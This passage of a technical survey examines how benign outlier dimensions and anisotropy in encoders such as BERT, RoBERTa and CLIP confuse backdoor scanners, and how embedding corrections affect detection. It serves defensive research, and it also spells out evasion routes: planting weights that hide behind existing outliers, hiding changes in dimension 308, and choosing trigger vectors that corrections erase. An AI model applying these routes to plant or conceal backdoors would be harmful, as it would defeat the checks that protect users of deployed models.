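Whether pruning removes an outlier dimension depends on how the defender measures activity. In image networks with ReLU activations, no value is below zero, so a low average means low activity. Coordinates of BERT's hidden state can be strongly negative, so a rule that removes the lowest averages, without taking absolute values, would remove a dimension that averages −10 before one that averages 0. The outliers in Google's and Hugging Face's copies of BERT-base have opposite signs, so the same rule might keep them in one copy and remove them from the other.

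Retraining after the pruning would probably repair most of the damage, since BERT fine-tunes almost normally without its outliers. Masking is a more serious concern, because a backdoor that used an outlier dimension would not be dormant and the method would leave it in place. Fine-Pruning also has a drawback unrelated to outliers. Liu and colleagues mention earlier findings that accuracy on normal data drops rapidly as the pruning proceeds.

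Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) instead prune neurons with a high ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest value in a neuron's activation map. In backdoored image networks, they found that the attack biased this norm more than the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the values) or the ℓ2 norm (the root of the sum of squares). Pruning these neurons lowered attack success and preserved accuracy on clean images.

Applied to text, with tokens in place of image positions, this method would be much more likely to remove benign outliers. Consider three invented dimensions in a text of 128 tokens:

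| Dimension | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ / ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary: 1 at every token | 1 | 11.3 | 0.09 |
| Steady outlier: 60 at every token | 60 | 679 | 0.09 |
| Spiking outlier: 60 at two tokens, 0.5 elsewhere | 60 | 85 | 0.71 |

The ℓ∞ norm alone flags both outliers. Dividing it by the ℓ2 norm gives a ratio that no longer flags the steady outlier but still flags the one that spikes. Clean encoders often have such spikes at separators and full stops. Cheng and colleagues worked with images, so their results don't show how often the ratio would flag a harmless outlier in BERT.

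### Comparing a dimension with its own past

BadActs, a defence for text classifiers, also uses a three-sigma rule, but outlier dimensions affect it much less. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, calculate a mean and a standard deviation for each neuron separately, using a small set of clean texts. Their neurons are the coordinates that each transformer block outputs, which makes 12 × 768 = 9,216 in BERT-base. For a new text x, the score is the share of neurons that stay within their normal range:

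NAS(x) = (1 / 9,216) · number of neurons i with |rᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ 3σᵢ

Here rᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation on clean text. The defence treats the text as poisoned if the score is too low. A dimension whose value is always near 60 counts as normal, because 60 is its mean. A large standard deviation in one dimension doesn't widen the range allowed for any other, so the masking in the invented example can't occur.

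Yi and colleagues tested the score on BERT-base with four datasets and four attacks. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) averaged 0.958, compared with 0.861 for the best earlier method. Range widths of three and four standard deviations gave similar AUCs (0.958 and 0.961), but two and five gave worse results.

Outlier dimensions can still have a small effect. For a typical clean text, about 25 of the 9,216 neurons would fall outside their range if they were normally distributed. A text with very unusual punctuation could push dimensions 308 and 381 out of range in all twelve layers, adding up to 24 more. That might cause a false alarm, but the two dimensions can't add more than 24, however extreme their values become.

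A benign outlier might even help reveal a POR backdoor. Suppose ordinary coordinates of the final [CLS] output have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an outlier has a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation. If the trigger sets every coordinate to +1 or −1, the ordinary ones stay within three standard deviations of their mean, while the outlier ends up 9 or 11 from its mean. A test on this output would flag only the benign dimension. But one abnormal neuron hardly changes the NAS score, so the test could miss the backdoor unless the trigger also disturbed earlier layers.

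BadActs tests inputs and doesn't determine whether a model is backdoored. Yi and colleagues set the threshold so that 20% of clean validation texts fail, so a clean model would produce alarms too. Texts that fail go to a repair step, which limits each neuron's activation to an interval that is as narrow as possible without reducing accuracy too much. The penalty on an interval's width grows fastest for the widest intervals, so it probably constrains outlier dimensions most. Limiting the activations of all texts, including those that passed the test, reduced accuracy on clean text from 93.1% to 90.7%. The loss of outlier values could account for part of that drop.

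### Classifiers trained on weight statistics

Some scanners never run the model. They summarise its weights, and a trained classifier uses the summary to predict whether the model is backdoored. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded several such methods in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes one that uses the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of each layer's weights, along with matrix norms and singular values. It reached an AUC of 0.95 in a language-processing round, and between 0.72 and 0.99 in the other rounds reported.

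Benign outliers dominate several of these statistics. In layer 11 of BERT-base, the largest LayerNorm bias is 1.234, in dimension 381, and the most negative is −0.667, in dimension 308. An attacker could set another bias to 0.6, about nine standard deviations from the mean, without changing the minimum or the maximum.

A planted value can even lower kurtosis. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, and adding a planted value of 4 to 767 ordinary values raises it to about 3.2. The two benign values of 20 raise it to about 100, and adding the planted value then lowers it to about 98. A classifier that had learned to associate high kurtosis with backdoors would give this model a slightly lower backdoor score after the attack.

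Reese and colleagues warn that sensitive weight tests may mistake naturally occurring outliers for backdoors. They add that pruning or quantization can change weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor. They don't give a false positive rate for either problem.

One result suggests that training a classifier can largely prevent it from mistaking a clean model's outliers for signs of a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that uses the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer. On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, it flagged 69% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. If the clean models used for training have the same outliers as the models under test, the classifier can learn that these outliers are normal.

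The protection may not extend to unfamiliar models. Yan and colleagues also trained backdoors into RoBERTa-base for 200 epochs at five times the usual learning rate. On a hate-speech dataset, detection of these models fell from 100% to 0% because their weights had moved far from anything in the classifier's training set. Here the classifier missed backdoored models, but it could just as easily flag a clean encoder from a different pretraining run, whose outliers have other sizes and signs.

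Subtracting a reference model deals with outliers more directly. In another TrojAI method, the scanner subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect model before classifying the difference. An outlier that both models inherited from the same pretrained encoder then largely cancels out. Reese and colleagues report the AUC with and without this step:

| TrojAI round | Without reference | With reference |
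| --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection (round 10) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition (round 11) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Object detection (round 13) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Question answering (round 15) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The improvement in question answering is the most relevant to BERT-style encoders. The experiment doesn't show how much of it came from removing outliers, because subtraction also removes every other weight pattern the models share. In round 13, the method performed close to chance with or without subtraction.

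In the same experiments, sorting the values in each weight tensor before classification discarded their positions, so that models whose hidden units were in different orders could be compared. For image networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 in one case and from 0.44 to 0.90 in another. In question answering, where the models usually started from pretrained encoders, it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. Outlier dimensions likewise keep their positions during fine-tuning but differ in position between separate pretraining runs.

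### Telling a planted neuron from a benign one

A planted neuron should respond to its trigger. Yi and colleagues plotted two neurons in a backdoored BERT and found that the trigger shifted the activations of one but hardly affected the other. Even when they trained a backdoor to keep triggered activations close to clean ones, some neurons remained far outside their normal range. Such a shift is good evidence of a backdoor if the defender has the trigger, but usually the defender must search for it. Benign dimensions also respond to particular tokens, so the defender could mistake a full stop for a trigger. The defender therefore also needs to show that the response changes the model's output in a suspicious way.

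Another possible test is to remove the neuron and see what breaks. Removing a planted neuron should disable the backdoor and leave ordinary performance intact, whereas BERT's benign outliers matter a great deal to clean performance. But the results that Kovaleva and colleagues report for fine-tuned models show how easily this test can go wrong:

| Dimension disabled | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Similarity (STS-B) | Grammar (CoLA) |
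| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 308 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −23.4 | −2.2 |
| 381 | −3.4 | −13.7 | −4.4 | −22.2 |
| Both | −20.8 | −27.9 | −44.1 | −32.3 |

A defender who tested only the sentiment task and disabled one dimension at a time would find that disabling 308 lowers the score by 0.6 points. The dimension would look like a neuron with no legitimate purpose, but disabling both dimensions lowers the score by 20.8 points. The result also depends on what the defender removes. Kovaleva and colleagues saw no significant change when they zeroed the outlier rows of the linear layers, but zeroing the LayerNorm parameters at the same positions did great damage.

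If disabling a dimension doesn't hurt the model, that is only weak evidence of a backdoor, because disabling almost any ordinary dimension doesn't hurt it either. Serious damage doesn't rule out a backdoor, since an attacker could put one in a dimension that the model needs. The test is more informative if the defender already has a candidate trigger and can check whether it stops working.

Comparing the model with its claimed base checkpoint is probably the most useful of these criteria, and it requires no trigger or labelled task. If a model is supposed to be a fine-tuned BERT-base, the defender can check whether its extreme dimensions are also extreme in a trusted copy of BERT-base. The copy has to come from the same pretraining run.

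A model trained from scratch has no such copy, but saved training checkpoints could help. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium, its LayerNorm parameters began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, and the outlier then grew gradually. A dimension that suddenly became extreme at the end of training would be harder to explain. However, an attacker who controlled the whole training run could plant the backdoor early or publish false checkpoints.

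The comparison should include the size and sign of each value as well as its position. Otherwise an attacker could hide a change in dimension 308, where the defender expects an extreme value. Even then, legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, and a backdoor made of many small changes may look the same. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy of the original, the defender can simply compare file checksums, as Kovaleva and colleagues recommend, which would reveal any change.

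## Clean models with backdoor-like triggers

A scanner can find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. A 25 × 25 pixel patch showing the eye and beak of a junco made one clean image classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and calls such a weakness a natural backdoor.

Anisotropy and natural backdoors cause false alarms in different ways. Anisotropy gives all texts similar embeddings, with or without a trigger. A natural backdoor is a specific change to the input that makes the outputs converge, and the embeddings can look normal without it. Correcting for a model's geometry should therefore prevent false alarms from anisotropy but not from natural backdoors.

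Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An exception is *Assimilation Matters*, which presents AMDET, a scanner for the text encoders of vision-language models such as CLIP.

### Similar tokens within one text

DECREE and LMSanitator compare the embeddings of different inputs. AMDET compares the N tokens of a single text, whose output vectors are x₁ to x_N:

Sim = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

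In a comparison of 375 ordinary and 375 triggered texts, the triggered ones had clearly higher similarity values, typically around 0.8, in backdoored versions of CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP. The paper attributes this to attention, which goes mostly to the start token in ordinary texts but moves to the trigger in triggered texts. During backdoor training, this shift and the rise in similarity happened at almost the same time.

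Concentrated attention doesn't make tokens similar by itself, or the start token would have the same effect in every clean text. It also matters what the other tokens read from the token they attend to. Suppose each token gives a share 1 − ε of its attention to one token with value vector v (the information that attention passes on), and the rest to a mixture uᵢ. If the mixtures all have the same length ‖u‖ and are perpendicular to v and to one another, two attention outputs have a cosine of

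(1 − ε)²‖v‖² / ( (1 − ε)²‖v‖² + ε²‖u‖² )

With ε = 0.1, this value is 0.99 if v is as long as the mixtures but only 0.45 if v is a tenth as long. The proof in *Assimilation Matters* assumes that triggers and start tokens differ in this way. The assumption fits the earlier account of attention sinks, in which a head attends to a separator because doing so adds almost nothing to its output.

Concentrated attention is weak evidence of a backdoor. When Reese and colleagues examined a poisoned Llama 2 on one prompt, the trigger received a lot of attention, but so did full stops and the markers that separate speakers.

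### How AMDET searches for a trigger

AMDET inserts one trainable vector directly after the start token in 4,000 ordinary texts and adjusts it to minimise a weighted sum of three losses. The assimilation loss falls as the tokens of each text become more similar to each other. The deviation loss falls as the output moves away from what the model gives without the vector. The anchor loss falls as the suspect model's output moves away from that of a trusted model from the same family, which should steer the search away from weaknesses that both models share.

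AMDET flags the model if the vector meets three conditions on test texts:

- Token similarity exceeds 0.8 in at least 99% of the texts.
- The cosine between the outputs with and without the vector is negative in at least 95% of them.
- The loss around the vector is shaped like a bowl, by a measure explained below.

An anisotropic encoder would probably make the similarity condition easier to meet and the deviation condition harder. Random tokens in RoBERTa's last layer already have an average cosine of 0.745, and tokens from the same text are presumably more alike. In the earlier invented encoder, with one dimension fixed at 60 and 767 dimensions of variance 1, the cosine stays at about 0.65 even when all the other dimensions flip sign, so a backdoor that doesn't change the fixed dimension could never meet the deviation condition.

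A POR backdoor would overwrite the fixed dimension, but its trigger would meet the deviation condition only if the attacker happened to choose the right sign. About 98% of triggered texts have a negative cosine with their originals if the predefined vector has −1 in that dimension, but fewer than 2% do if it has +1. The search might still find another vector that passes. *Assimilation Matters* doesn't test BERT or RoBERTa, so these effects are inferences from the scanner's formulas.

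### Natural backdoors in CLIP

The same search succeeded on OpenAI's official CLIP, which the paper treats as clean. When the researchers fed the resulting vector to an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, it produced nearly identical images regardless of the rest of the prompt. They compare the weakness to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that mislead a model on many inputs.

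This is good evidence that a clean text encoder can contain a direction that acts like a trigger. The vector need not correspond to any word, so an attacker may not be able to produce it by typing. LMSanitator also searches with trainable vectors, so natural backdoors may account for some of its 29 false positives.

To separate natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET computes the loss on a small two-dimensional grid around the vector. At each interior point it estimates two curvatures, the eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives. Positive curvatures mean the loss surface bends upwards, like a bowl. AMDET classifies the backdoor as planted if at least 80% of the curvatures are positive.

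The paper explains that an attacker's training creates a true minimum, whereas a vector found in a clean model need not be one. This isn't fully convincing, because the scanner minimises the loss in both cases and should end near a minimum whenever the search converges. The paper also attributes the lopsided surfaces of clean models partly to a remaining slope, but a constant slope has no curvature and can't change the eigenvalues.

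### AMDET's error rate on clean models

*Assimilation Matters* tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean fine-tuned models. Averaged over six experiments, AMDET had a recall of 88.89%, a precision of 91.87% and an F1 score of 89.90%. Penalising token similarity during training did little to help attackers evade detection, since AMDET still detected 97% of their models at the strongest penalty.

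The paper doesn't state how many clean models AMDET flagged. If an experiment has equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, however, the false positive rate is

recall · (1 / precision − 1)

This gives about 13% for CLIP and LongCLIP and 0% for SigLIP. AMDET also missed about 21% of the backdoored SigLIP models, versus 2% to 9% for the other two families. The paper suggests that SigLIP's embeddings may be more dispersed, which would make the search harder. If so, the encoder's geometry affected both kinds of error, as expected with fixed thresholds. But all the clean models descend from three pretrained encoders, and the paper didn't measure their anisotropy.

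The contribution of the curvature filter is also uncertain, because there was no test without it. A separate experiment on CLIP varied its threshold. The last column again assumes equal numbers of clean and backdoored models:

| Positive curvatures required | Precision | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 63.4% | 100% | 58% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 100% | 45% |
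| 80% | 75.7% | 97.3% | 31% |
| 90% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 25% |

Raising the requirement from 60% to 80% nearly halved the false positives and lowered the detection rate by less than three percentage points. The filter therefore seems very useful, whatever the reason. But a false positive rate of 31% on clean models is still high, and it conflicts with the 13% from the main experiment on CLIP at the same setting. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

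### Natural triggers in image classifiers

Size doesn't separate planted triggers from natural ones in image classifiers. Liu, Shen and colleagues examined round 2 of TrojAI, where planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models. One of these models had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol, and the trigger ABS found resembled the symbol on the target sign.

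EX-RAY checks whether a trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes. It takes a trigger from another scanner that turns class V into class T, and then works in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between V and T images, also swap the labels.
2. Find the corresponding set for V images with and without the trigger.
3. Treat the trigger as natural if the two sets largely overlap.

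The sets overlapped a lot for the octagonal signs but very little for a planted purple polygon. EX-RAY removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives but increased false negatives by 0–30%. EX-RAY can't examine an encoder alone, which has no classes to compare, so a defender would have to add a classifier first. It might also mistake a planted trigger for a natural one if the attacker built the trigger from features of the target class.

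Natural triggers can also cover a whole picture. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DECK*, found a change in colour tone that made a normally trained classifier label 96% of pictures of one kind of fish as a bird. Their method repeatedly searches for such changes and trains the model to classify the altered pictures correctly. On ten pretrained TrojAI models, this training made the change needed to turn one class into another 89% larger on average. Tao and colleagues also report that the method can eliminate all the false positives of the top scanner in the TrojAI competition.

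Hardening doesn't show whether an alarm was false, because it also reduced the average success of six planted attacks from 99% to 2%. An alarm that stops after hardening could have come from a planted backdoor or a natural one.

### Do natural backdoors cause false positives?

Reese and colleagues hypothesise that detectors make more false positives on clean models with natural weaknesses. To find likely examples, they looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged, and found 126 among 1,730 (7%) over twelve rounds. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in that round.

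Misjudged models had also often received stronger adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately perturbed inputs. This is surprising, because Tao and colleagues found that such training usually makes natural triggers harder to create. But the pattern didn't appear in every round, and Reese and colleagues compared many settings one at a time, so a few differences could easily be due to chance.

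They tested for natural triggers directly in round 11, whose models classified images of traffic signs. They optimised patches to change the predicted label in both clean and poisoned models. In poisoned models, small patches on the sign, similar in form to the planted triggers, sometimes succeeded more than 80% of the time, often because they reproduced the planted trigger. After excluding patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, they found no small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers nearly always worked.

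Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's results. However, teams had widely misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in round 11, so there were hardly any false positives that natural triggers could have caused. Reese and colleagues leave the key comparison, between the strength of a model's natural weaknesses and a detector's false positive rate, for future work.

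### Diagnosing a flagged encoder

When a scanner flags an encoder, a defender can check for anisotropy first and then for a real trigger. The sequence below combines ideas from research on embedding geometry and backdoor scanners, and it still needs testing on models known to be clean or backdoored.

The defender first computes the scanner's statistic on ordinary texts without a trigger, using the same layer and output as the scan. If the result passes the threshold, the alarm is not evidence of a trigger. The encoder could still have a backdoor, so the defender should keep checking.

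The next step is to subtract the mean, remove the rogue dimensions, and repeat the measurement with and without the candidate trigger. The mean has to come from ordinary texts, because subtracting the triggered texts' own mean would remove the convergence the test is meant to detect. In the invented encoder, the correction lowers a mild trigger's cosine from 0.90 to 0.43, while a trigger that causes almost complete collapse stays near 0.99. The defender should keep both the raw and corrected measurements, since an attacker could hide part of the signal in a rogue dimension.

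Finally, the defender repeats the search on the corrected embeddings and tests any candidate trigger on texts that the search didn't use. If it still works, the defender tries it in a trusted copy of the claimed base model. A trainable vector transfers only between models that share a pretraining run, because the dimensions of separately pretrained models don't correspond. For other models, the defender needs a trigger made of words.

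| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary texts already pass the threshold | anisotropy | ignore this alarm and scan corrected embeddings |
| Triggered texts are similar only before correction | anisotropy, perhaps with a mild effect of the candidate | reject the candidate, but search again |
| The candidate works only on the texts used in the search | overfitting by the search | search again with more texts |
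| It works on new texts and in the trusted copy | natural backdoor inherited from the base model | record the weakness and look for words that exploit it |
| It works on new texts but not in the trusted copy | planted backdoor, or a weakness from fine-tuning | don't deploy the model until further tests explain the difference |

If the candidate trigger also works in the trusted copy, tampering after release is unlikely, but the original developer could still have planted it. If it works only in the suspect model, the defender can fine-tune several trusted copies on similar data. If the same weakness appears in those copies, fine-tuning is the more likely cause.

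## Correcting the embeddings before testing

Before running a scan, a defender can remove most of the anisotropy in an encoder's embeddings by subtracting the average embedding of ordinary texts from each one. Other corrections also reduce uneven variance, but some of them can erase the traces of a backdoor. All of these corrections change only the embeddings that the scanner compares, so they don't harm the encoder's performance as disabling outlier dimensions inside the network would.

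### Six corrections

In the formulas below, x is an embedding, μ is the mean over a sample of ordinary texts, σᵢ is the standard deviation of dimension i, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are the leading principal components, the directions along which the sample varies most.

| Correction | Corrected embedding | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centring | x − μ | very uneven variance |
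| Standardization | (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ in each dimension | correlations between dimensions |
| Dropping rogue dimensions | x without the few dimensions that dominate the cosine | the shared component in the other dimensions |
| Removing D leading components | y − Σⱼ (uⱼ · y) uⱼ, where y = x − μ and j runs from 1 to D | uneven variance in the other directions |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ) | clusters and other structure beyond the covariance |
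| Rank correlation | the rank of each xᵢ among the values in x | a shared component spread over many dimensions |

Centring subtracts the mean embedding, which brings the average cosine similarity down to about 0 but doesn't change the shape of the distribution. If one dimension varies far more than the others, it still determines which texts look similar. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) therefore removes a few leading principal components from word vectors as well as the mean. It suggests removing about one component per hundred dimensions, which would be roughly seven in BERT-base.

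Whitening rescales every principal direction to a variance of 1. The squared length of a whitened embedding is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance of x from the mean, so a test that uses this distance whitens the data implicitly. As *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) explains, many matrices W whiten the same data, provided that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. They all produce the same cosines, so the choice matters only to a test that examines individual dimensions.

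Rank correlation limits the influence of any single value. In the invented encoder with one dimension fixed at 60, that dimension has the highest rank in every text, and the average similarity of unrelated texts falls from 0.82 to 0.004. But ranking doesn't help if half the dimensions have a mean of +1 and half a mean of −1, all with a standard deviation of 1. The average cosine is then 0.50 and the average rank correlation is 0.53.

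### Comparisons with human judgements

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of these corrections on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They took 4,577 word pairs, covering 1,894 words, from four collections of human similarity ratings (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500). They averaged each word's embeddings over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences to get one vector per word, then checked how closely the similarities between these vectors followed the human ratings.

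Standardization worked best, consistently improving results everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often by less. Centring alone also helped a lot, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions with very high variance still dominated cosine similarity. Removing seven components gave poor results in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of removed components significantly improved GPT-2's final layer.

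Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested whitening. They estimated the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per model, then measured the correlation with human ratings for words (WordSim-353 and SimLex-999) and sentences (STS-B). SimCSE-BERT is a BERT model with added contrastive training:

| Encoder | Average cosine | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
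| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 0.821 → 0.002 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 → 0.001 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 → 0.001 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |

(Their BERT is the cased version, which may be one reason why its average cosine is so much higher than Parupudi's 0.549.)

Ono and colleagues found that whitening nearly eliminated anisotropy in all three encoders but made two of them worse at comparing sentences. *WhiteningBERT* (2021), however, reports better average results on sentence similarity. Its code estimates the mean and covariance from the same embeddings that it corrects. Ono and colleagues always estimated them from Wikipedia, and they suspect that the mismatch between Wikipedia and the test sentences hurt the contrastive models. A defender should therefore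 probably estimate these statistics from texts similar to those in the scan.

Corrections can also harm an encoder that doesn't need them. Parupudi removed ten leading components from each of 19 encoders. In the nine with concentrated variance, the correlation between cosine similarity and the reference scores rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten, it fell by 0.014, presumably because their leading components contained useful information. Rank correlation outperformed cosine similarity by 0.053 in the first group but hardly at all in the second.

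Better agreement with people doesn't prove that a scanner would make fewer mistakes. Ono and colleagues' main experiment is closer to scanning because it uses cosines to reach a verdict. They ran ten tests of bias and other word associations on seven models, and whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases. Twelve associations lost significance and ten gained it, so anisotropy may have caused both false positives and false negatives. The amount of anisotropy poorly predicted the number of changes, which was five in BERT but only one in RoBERTa.

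### Centring the constant dimension

In the invented encoder from the discussion of collapse tests, the mean of ordinary texts is c in the constant dimension and 0 in the other 767. Subtracting it leaves 0 in the constant dimension. If a trigger gives the other dimensions a correlation of r between texts, the average cosine is then

767 · r / 767 = r

The baseline is 0 and full collapse gives 1, whatever the value of c:

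| c | Baseline, raw | Baseline, centred | Mild trigger (r = 0.43), raw | Mild trigger, centred | Full collapse, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 28 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1 |

Centring works only if the constant dimension stays constant. Suppose a harmless phrase lowers it from 60 to 32 in every text without changing the other dimensions. The raw cosine falls from 0.82 to 0.57, but the centred cosine rises from 0 to 0.51 because all the texts now share a deviation of −28. The scanner could wrongly flag this as partial collapse.

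Standardization would make this problem worse, since it divides by a standard deviation close to 0. Its effect can also differ between BERT's two outlier dimensions. If the normalized values in layer 11 have a standard deviation of about 1, dividing by the actual standard deviation shrinks changes in dimension 308 to 0.6 of their size but magnifies changes in dimension 381 by a factor of 5.4. A defender can set a minimum for σᵢ, or drop dimensions that are nearly constant and far from zero.

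### Odd texts and tampered models

Corrected embeddings have a practical use in anomaly detection, which somewhat resembles backdoor scanning. In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026) extracted embeddings from pretrained models and used standard algorithms to find texts unlike the training data. They found that a simple post-processing step to fit the embeddings to the algorithms' assumptions can significantly improve detection. Models trained to judge similarity seemed to have a more suitable geometry even before this step. Most of the experiments used classification tasks from MTEB, a large embedding benchmark, recast as anomaly detection.

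However, anomaly detection assumes the model is sound and looks for unusual texts, whereas a backdoor scanner must judge the model itself using only ordinary texts. A correction that makes unusual texts easier to detect therefore won't necessarily help identify backdoored models.

A detector designed for backdoors can be good at catching triggered texts but provide little evidence about whether a model is backdoored. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents DAN, which measures a text's Mahalanobis distance from clean texts in every layer of BERT. It standardizes the distances within each layer and uses the largest as the score. On a sentiment dataset with six attacks, DAN missed 0.51% of triggered texts on average, compared with 9.31% for the best earlier method. Like BadActs, it would also produce alarms in a clean model, because its threshold rejects about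 5% of clean texts.

A backdoor can look sparse in one test and dense in another. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoned training images have far fewer close neighbours than clean ones. An attack on CLIP can succeed when only 0.01% of the training data is poisoned, so most of a poisoned image's neighbours are probably clean. A collapse test instead adds the trigger to every text and checks whether the embeddings form a tight group.

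### How a correction can remove the evidence

Centring erases a collapse if the defender computes the mean from triggered texts. In a batch of 128 centred embeddings of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is always −1/127, or about −0.008, even if the embeddings were almost identical before centring.

The attacker could also choose a predefined vector v close to the mean of ordinary texts. Centring would then remove v even if the mean were computed from clean texts. But this choice would limit the attacker to the label that the user's classifier gives to an average embedding, and the raw cosine would still be close to 1.

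Removing leading components is riskier if the sample contains triggered texts. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses the top component of mixed data to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. For example, suppose the 768 dimensions of clean embeddings are independent with a variance of 1, and 5% of the texts contain a trigger for a POR vector of +1s and −1s. The variance is about 37 along the POR vector and about 1 in every other direction, so the correction would remove the direction that reveals the attack. Removing seven components computed from clean texts would reduce the squared length of a randomly chosen POR vector by only about 7/768, or 0.9%.

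Whitening can hide triggered texts from a test that looks for large distances. If triggered texts make up a tenth of the sample and all have the embedding v, their squared Mahalanobis distance can't exceed 9, however far v is from the clean texts. Clean texts average about 850 in the same example, so the triggered texts look more typical than the clean ones. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes a related failure. Ordinary whitening of contaminated data makes all directions equivalent, so a search for the leading component finds the poisoned direction only by chance. The paper's defence uses a covariance estimate that resists contamination. A cosine-based collapse test is less vulnerable, because identical embeddings stay identical after whitening.

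Clean texts can cause trouble too if there are too few of them. The covariance matrix of 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate entries, and whitening magnifies the directions whose variance the sample underestimates. The calculations below assume normally distributed embeddings with a true variance of 1 in every direction:

| Sentences in the sample | Range of estimated variances | Average squared distance of new clean texts |
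| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.02 to 3.5 | about 3,300 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 to 2.6 | about 1,250 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 to 1.18 | about 774 |

The correct distance is 768, and the texts used for the estimate average about that in all three rows. New clean texts therefore look abnormal if the sample is small. DAN reduces this problem by using one covariance matrix for all classes and setting aside a fifth of its clean texts to calibrate the distances. Ono and colleagues add 0.001 to every variance before inverting, which limits the magnification to a factor of about 32. Standardization needs far less data. With the 2,000 sentences LMSanitator uses, each standard deviation would typically be accurate to within about 2%.

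Ranking can hide a POR backdoor even though it uses no estimated statistics. If v consists of equal numbers of +1s and −1s, small random differences between the embeddings of triggered texts decide the order within each half. Two almost identical embeddings then have a rank correlation of only about 0.75. If every entry of v is −1, as in one POR-1 vector, the correlation is about 0. Subtracting the clean mean before ranking should largely solve this in a real encoder, because the mean usually varies much more across dimensions than the embeddings of triggered texts differ from each other.

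### The suspect model's statistics or a reference model's

For a collapse test, the mean should normally come from the suspect model's own embeddings of clean texts, at the layer the scanner examines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions are specific to a model and a layer, so using statistics from another model or layer may correct the wrong dimensions.

Subtracting the mean of a separately pretrained reference encoder can increase anisotropy. If the suspect and the reference each have a dimension fixed at 60, but in different positions, the subtraction leaves the suspect's 60 in place and adds −60 in the other position. This raises the average cosine from 0.82 to 0.90. A reference from the same pretraining run is much safer. If fine-tuning moved the constant dimension from 60 to 50, subtracting the reference mean would leave an average cosine of only 0.12.

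Correcting embeddings with the suspect model's own statistics can hide tampering that affects all texts. If a careless attacker has pulled even ordinary embeddings towards the predefined vector, the defender subtracts that shift along with the normal mean. The shift would show up in a comparison with a trusted copy of the base model, so the defender can correct the scan with the suspect model's statistics and separately compare that model's means and standard deviations with the copy's.

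### Choosing a correction for each test

Nobody seems to have tested DECREE, LMSanitator or ABS on corrected embeddings, so the choices below follow from how the corrections and scanners work.

| Correction | Collapse test using cosine | Test comparing activations between dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centring | suitable as the default | removes constant offsets but not uneven variance |
| Standardization | suitable, with a minimum for σᵢ | suitable as the default |
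| Dropping rogue dimensions | useful as a second check | unsuitable, because a planted signal may be in a dropped dimension |
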